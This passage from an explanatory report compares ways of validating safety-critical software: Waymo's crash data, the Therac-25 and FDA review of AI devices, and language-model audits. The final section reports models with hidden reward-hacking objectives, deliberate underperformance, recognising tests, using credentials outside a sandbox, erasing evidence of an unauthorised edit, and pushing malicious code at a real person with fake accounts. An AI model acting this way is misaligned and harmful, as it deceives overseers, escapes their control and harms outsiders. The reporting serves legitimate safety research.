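Waymo nevertheless pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that dividing them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that researchers studying automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' systems. The approval process is supposed to provide confidence in a new release or a new city, and each good result on the road is evidence that the process works.

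The record gives this argument some support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. After 271.3 million miles and many releases, the reduction is 82 per cent. Across the five cities, Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate ranges from under two to nearly seven. If updates often made the cars much worse at avoiding crashes, these numbers should vary more.

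Waymo's fleet also accumulates miles much faster than Kalra and Paddock expected. It drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so a release that stays in use for two months covers about 34 million. Human drivers would average seven serious crashes over that distance. If the release had none, Waymo could show that it was safer than human drivers in terms of serious crashes, but by then the release would be about to be replaced. Thirty-four million miles is far too few to show the same for deaths.

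The argument from miles driven is weakest for kinds of driving that Waymo has only recently begun. Waymo started carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, and its crash comparison covers only surface streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* records that in April 2026 several cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that it returned to freeways in July.

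After that fix, three Waymo taxis still entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, even though Waymo had taken corrective action after the incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too.

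Flooding caused another recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Someone who had read the driving software's code might not have foreseen this or the ramp closures. But an engineer listing the hazards of a freeway would surely have included roadworks, and could have staged them on a test track.

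### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, who criticised Toyota's throttle design in court, has long argued that a good average does not make a driverless car safe. One reason is that there are so many kinds of rare event. If there were 1,000 different surprises, each of which a car met on average once in 100 million miles and handled badly, a fleet would meet about 95 of them in 10 million miles. Fixing all 95 would cut the rate of badly handled surprises by less than a tenth.

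Waymo replies that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that its crash rates would be higher if they handled those situations badly. In the imaginary example, a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have met more than 900 of the 1,000 surprises. The reply is persuasive for events of roughly that frequency, but it does not cover rarer events or surprises introduced by a new release.

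Koopman also objects that a lower total can hide harm that has shifted from one group to another, for example from passengers to pedestrians. The figures Waymo reports are reassuring on this point, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. The smallest reduction, 48 per cent, is in crashes where one vehicle runs into the back of another. But the data have no category for children at bus stops or for road workers. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other.

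Koopman's third objection is that judging by averages excuses negligence. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus can't avoid a fine by pointing to years without an accident, and he thinks a computer driver should have the same duty of care. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports his complaint that overall safety figures can be used as publicity to play down unusual cases and minor incidents. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo doing 17 miles per hour hit a child who had run out between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) says the child had minor injuries. This counts as one injury crash in the statistics, which don't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly there.

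Templeton replied, using an example of two cars, that rejecting the safer car means more people get hurt. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a strong argument against banning the cars but a poor one for tolerating a particular dangerous behavior, because the company can correct the behavior and keep the benefit. California's regulator followed similar reasoning when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on ordinary streets, where its record is good.

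### What the rules require

As with Toyota's throttle, no American federal agency has to approve a driverless car's software before the car goes into service. But since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Waymo's data come from these reports. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that this reporting is not good enough for monitoring a large expansion. States can add their own conditions. California requires a permit, and to get one a company has to state where its cars can drive and certify that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe.

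Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, requires self-driving cars to be approved before they are used on the road. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. It is also harder to check by counting crashes because, as Waymo points out, nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

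Under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety analysis and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must show that any simulations it relies on are credible, and must report on safety once the cars are in use. As guidance, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing by driving alone that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average 20 miles per hour, so the authority has to rely on the other evidence. Neither the British nor the European rules require an official to read the program line by line or to analyse a network's weights.

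Two voluntary standards cover what such a safety argument should contain. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation but sets no minimum number of test miles. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address, and calls for independent assessment. It also calls for the company to keep measuring in service whether the claims in its safety case are still true. After a school bus incident, for instance, Waymo would have to ask which claim had failed as well as which line of code to change.

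ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 to components whose behaviour comes from training. Developers have to derive safety requirements for a network, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, analyse how the network might go wrong, and monitor it after release. For example, the developers of a pedestrian detector would have to justify how many of their images show children, rain or darkness. EASA wants something similar for aircraft. In both cases, somebody still has to find out how the finished vehicle behaves.

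## Medical devices: from radiotherapy software to learned image readers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers sell most medical devices if they show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, reached the market this way. Nearly all the machine-learned systems that now read mammograms and other scans reach it the same way.

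### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The Therac-25 could treat a tumour with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam, which magnets spread over the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire while the turntable was set for electrons.

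An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one programmer had written over several years.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needed electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor back, changed the letter to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The software was running several tasks at once, and two of them ended up with different instructions.

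| Operator | Task that set the beam | Task that moved the turntable |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the form with "x" | Reads "x" and starts setting magnets for X-rays, which takes about eight seconds | Chooses the X-ray position |
| Changes "x" to "e" | Does not notice the change | Chooses the electron position |
| Returns to the bottom of the screen | Finishes with the X-ray settings | Keeps the electron position |
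| Sees "beam ready" and starts treatment | Strong beam | Equipment for a weak beam |

The program was supposed to check for changes while it set the magnets. It paused for each magnet, but checked during a pause only if a marker was on. The pause routine switched the marker off when it finished, so the program detected changes only during the first pause. AECL later corrected this part of the fault by switching the marker off only after the last magnet. It also had to correct a related mistake, which let the program treat the form as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, even if the operator had since moved it back up.

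The patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads. Simulations later suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in under a second. The beam overwhelmed the dose detector, which reported too little radiation, and the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. In April the same sequence killed another patient at the same hospital.

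### Why nobody had seen the fault

AECL had mostly tested the Therac-25 as a whole. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. But the fault appeared only when an operator changed the type of treatment and finished editing within eight seconds, and operators became that fast only with practice. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers ran tests for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the operator's help, but only after practising the keystrokes.

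More varied testing might have found the Therac-25 fault. The Therac-20 contained the same fault, and at the University of Chicago its fuses sometimes blew three times a week when new students were learning to use it. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance, and nobody traced it to the software until after the deaths in Tyler.

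In January 1987 a different fault caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check. Testers would have needed luck to find the mistake, but a reviewer who asked what happened when the counter was full would have had a good chance of finding it.

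AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. When the FDA later asked for the software's test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed.

Leveson and Turner concluded that "system testing alone is not adequate" and called for extensive testing and formal analysis of the separate parts of such software. But they did not think better bug-hunting would have been enough, because there is always another bug. They thought a machine must, like the Therac-20, remain safe when its software goes wrong. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's look back after 30 years, gives a gloomy assessment, reporting that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

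### What the FDA asks of ordinary software

Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the Therac-25 case, wrote in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator's timing. FDA's general guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), states that testing is necessary but in most cases cannot by itself establish that software is fit for its intended use. It advises makers to combine testing with other methods, which may include code inspection and static analysis, and to do more checking where a failure would be more dangerous. Where possible, someone other than the developer should do the checking.

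Of the 242 recalls that the FDA attributed to software between 1992 and 1998, 192 involved defects that makers introduced when they changed a product after its release. The agency therefore advises makers to analyse how even a small change could affect the whole program, and then to retest the parts at risk.

This guidance is not binding, but the law requires makers to validate their software. Makers can choose their methods, so they need not have every line reviewed. The FDA has since replaced only the guidance's section on software used in manufacturing and quality control.

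### Accepting a network on its accuracy

A network that reads scans runs on ordinary code, which the same guidance covers. But checking that code cannot show whether the network recognises disease, so makers measure its accuracy on patients whose data was not used in training. They usually measure sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The FDA does not require makers to explain the network's weights.

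In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading them. Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company behind it, and colleagues reported the main evidence in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018). They had usable results for 819 people with diabetes, 198 of whom had eye damage severe enough that the system was meant to detect it. The system's sensitivity was 87.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and its specificity was 90.7 per cent (88.3 to 92.7).

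Both results beat the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent, but the true sensitivity could still be below 85 per cent because it was measured on only 198 people. If a system is right for a share p of n people, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) either side of p. For sensitivity, that is nearly five percentage points.

Many makers provide less evidence. RAPS (2025), a news service for regulatory specialists, describes a study of 903 authorised AI devices. About 56 per cent had a clinical performance study, most often one that used past records. For almost a quarter, the makers reported doing no such study, and for nearly a fifth the documents did not include this information.

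### The Swedish trial

A system that is accurate on stored scans may not help in a clinic, because doctors may ignore it or trust it too much. The strongest test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whose care involves the system. The Swedish MASAI trial was a test of this kind for breast screening, with 105,934 women who joined in 2021 and 2022.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, the commercial system Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the second method found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

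Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result and tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the final results.

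| | With AI (95% range) | Standard reading (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

The university's announcement emphasised 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. The true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, which is just within the 20 per cent increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The trial therefore shows that AI support is not much worse on this measure, but leaves open whether it is better.

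The rise in sensitivity is firmer evidence of a benefit, particularly because it came from invasive cancers, but detecting harmless cancers can raise sensitivity too. The trial did not measure deaths or test the system without radiologists. Such evidence is hard to get because it requires so many participants. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in 2026, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

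### Few trials and uncertain recall figures

Trials of any kind are rare for these devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, checked every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025 and linked only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Three of those trials mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness, while 28 mainly measured accuracy or something similarly indirect.

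The count of 34 is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and their list includes no trials run solely in one country outside the United States. It therefore seems to leave out MASAI, even though the FDA has cleared Transpara, the software MASAI tested. But even if the true number were three times as high, more than nine in ten devices would have no registered trial.

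Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it, with a 95 per cent range of 1.6 to 4.7. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

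Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Devices with no information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies, but the uncertainty range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Both studies also include physical machines with some AI in them, which can be recalled for reasons unrelated to the network's accuracy, such as overheating.

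### Rules for documents and updates

In January 2025, the FDA proposed more specific advice for AI devices in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends what makers should document to support their claims of safety and effectiveness, and how they should manage risks throughout a product's life. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and the FDA lists the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its planned guidance.

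FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a device maker ask in advance for permission to make certain changes. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If FDA grants permission, the maker can release updates that the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

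A company's plan to retrain its mammogram reader on images from a new scanner might require the new version to reach a stated sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test images. If the FDA approved this plan, it would be approving a test for a network that does not yet exist, so the safety of the update would depend almost entirely on how good the test was.

In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that it might assess the competence of devices built on generative AI, which can produce text and other open-ended answers, somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. A device would have to pass benchmark tests and then a clinical check that it performs as intended before it reached patients. David Rostcheck similarly proposed examining a driverless car's performance as regulators examine a person's.

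### London's drugs and Rudin's readable models

The philosopher Alex John London defended this reliance on results in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. Plausible theories, meanwhile, have often led doctors to give useless or harmful treatments, so London thinks a good explanation is a poor substitute for evidence that something works. In his view, requiring explainable systems could lead to more deaths if those systems were less accurate. He would still limit each system to the tasks it had been validated for.

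Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that this sacrifice of accuracy is often imaginary. When the data are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, a model simple enough to read can often be as accurate as an opaque one if its developers put in the work. She also distrusted explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model always gave the same output as the original, nobody would need the original, so any such explanation must sometimes be wrong.

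*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, recounts a 1990s project that supports Rudin. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, so sending them home would have been dangerous. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody would notice.

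Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern made its predictions more accurate. London could answer that the researchers were testing the wrong thing, since predicting deaths under existing care is different from deciding who can do without that care. A randomised trial would have tested the decision itself, but patients might have died before it revealed the problem, whereas reading the rule revealed it without risk to anyone.

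Rudin's case is harder to make for scans, because the inputs are millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. She proposes building networks that support a result by showing which parts of the image resemble known examples. A doctor can judge whether a comparison is sensible, but the network's weights still determine what counts as a resemblance.

### How far a network resembles a drug

London's comparison with drugs, taken literally, would require much more testing than most AI devices receive. Makers of new drugs normally have to run large randomised trials before they can sell them. Patients respond differently to a drug, but the drug itself is the same molecule in every hospital. An image reader has to work with different scanners and after changes to its own software, as well as with different patients.

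Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied these problems with a mammogram reader made by Google. They first ran it on stored screening images from 115,973 British women, 2,001 of whom had cancers that doctors found at that screening or within 39 months. The system's sensitivity was 54.1 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the human. Both sensitivities look low because more than half of the cancers were found only after the screening. For cancers found at the screening, the system's sensitivity was 91.3 per cent.

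The formula above gives margins of about 2.2 percentage points for the system's sensitivity and 0.1 for its specificity. But these margins account only for chance variation in sampling similar women and scans. On one newer scanner model, the system would have recalled 10.9 per cent of women for further checks, compared with 6.3 per cent on the older model from the same manufacturer.

The researchers then connected the system to two working screening services in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the system's cut-off score for recalling a woman, and its rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The system still ranked cancers above healthy scans about as well as it had on the old images, so most of the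 problem was the cut-off.

Other systems have failed more seriously in use. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

Updating the software can also move a clinic away from the procedure that a trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. In MASAI, the top score decided which mammograms a second radiologist read, so a clinic that installs the new version no longer follows quite the same procedure.

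Monitoring can catch some of these changes faster than others. Kelly and colleagues noticed the excess recalls within two weeks because a recall rate can be measured immediately. A fall in sensitivity would have been much harder to detect. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in that part of the study, and a cancer that both the system and the radiologists missed might not be found until the woman's next screening, three years later.

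## Language models: behavioural tests compared with looking inside

Software that reads mammograms gives an image the same score whether the image comes from a trial or a clinic. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, may behave differently in tests than in real use, because the text they receive often contains clues about whether it comes from a tester or a real user. Developers still rely heavily on tests, in which they give a model thousands of questions and tasks and check what it does. They can also use interpretability methods to search the model's weights and internal activity for problems the tests missed.

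### A hidden objective for people to find

One way to compare these approaches is to plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then examined the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

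Four teams and one model are too few to rank the teams' methods. The experiment is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a similar game to test ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform (*Updates on AISI's work*). Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators could not identify these models from their outputs alone.

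### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to admit its behaviour, by a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models.

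The agent could always talk to the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

Some of the tools only changed how the agent questioned the model. In text completion, for instance, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. Other tools worked on the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder separates this activity into patterns that people can label, such as "AI regulation". An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. Steering changes that activity directly, for example to make honest answers more likely.

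| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts that a second model wrote in bulk | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of a user, prompted in bulk | 53.2% |
| Answers with a fixed opening, prompted in bulk | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from the outside. Tools that looked inside raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points with models given the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

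The results differed greatly between behaviours, which the averages don't show. In one of the easier models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16 with conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with text completion in bulk. But none of the tools for looking inside a model helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The agent found it after asking the model to write a user's message. The model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent checked how it treated people from different companies.

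The tools for looking inside models scored low partly because of the agent's limitations. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those faults. False warnings had similarly distracted the static analysis team in NASA's rover experiment. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might have made better use of the same evidence.

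It is also unclear how well these results apply to faults that nobody planted. Training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer internal traces than ordinary training does, which would make the planted faults easier to find.

### When a model does not explain itself

Questioning works best on models that readily reveal their biases. For *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and had an auditing agent look for them. An agent limited to questioning did better on models that revealed their bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79.

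*Pando* (2026) tests the same idea more directly, using models that give truthful, misleading or no explanations of their decisions. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any method of looking inside. When they were missing or misleading, the agents did better with gradient-based attribution, which calculates how much a small change in each part of the input would alter the output. Looking inside is therefore most useful when the model's explanations are unreliable, but an auditor of a real model doesn't know in advance whether they are.

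Newer tools may change the comparison. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an automated test on a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and sometimes succeeded even without the model's training data.

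Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words labelled the step "cleanup to avoid detection". A test that checked only whether the model had finished its task might have recorded a pass.

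### Whether a model behaves the same in use

Ordinary testing relies on a program behaving the same way in a test as in use. Testers of conventional software try to ensure this by matching tests to the operational profile. A test of a language model can match real use in every way the testers thought of and still contain a clue that it is a test, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. The model may then "recognise" the test, meaning only that its words or internal activity represent the situation as a test.

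A model that recognises tests could severely weaken the failure-free test rule. Normally, 3,000 passed tests support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 tasks, at 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about real use, and the claim weakens to fewer than one failure in 100. If it recognises every test, no number of passes can support the claim.

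Developers have used different methods to measure how often their models recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that in 2025 the model objected that it was in a test, or refused to answer, about 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found that patterns associated with fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. This finding required both interpretability and testing, because the researchers had to alter the model's internal activity and then test it again.

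The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic has since reported a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if these signs appear to have influenced a choice the model made. On this measure, the rate was 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

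These figures come from a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In it, cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the report published with the model, hardly estimates how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair because a model might recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

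The missing estimate makes one of Anthropic's best results hard to interpret. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an agent away from other files and systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

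A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The size of the drop may not be typical, because the work took only a couple of days and peralice picked the change of wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests.

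Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Later models may be better at telling the difference, so testers would have to repeat the check for each new model.

### A real person mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026 a model made the opposite mistake. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a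 real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

The model's written reasoning had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulated internet to find out whether this explained the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

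With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

Asking this model what it should do would therefore have made it look much better than watching it work. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

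Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios in which attacking an outsider might help solve a cybersecurity exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
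| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, which Opus 5.5 never did. The reasoning GPT-5.5 wrote out before acting mostly cited practical obstacles, so the model might go further when an attack is easier. Such reasoning is easier to read than weights, but the researchers warn that they had no clear way to verify it.

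Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs, but the model identified that purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models mentioned the possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become safer or only better at recognising this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

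The result for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is uncertain for a different reason. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tools' responses were fabricated. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. GPT-6 Astra might have behaved differently on the real internet, but its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

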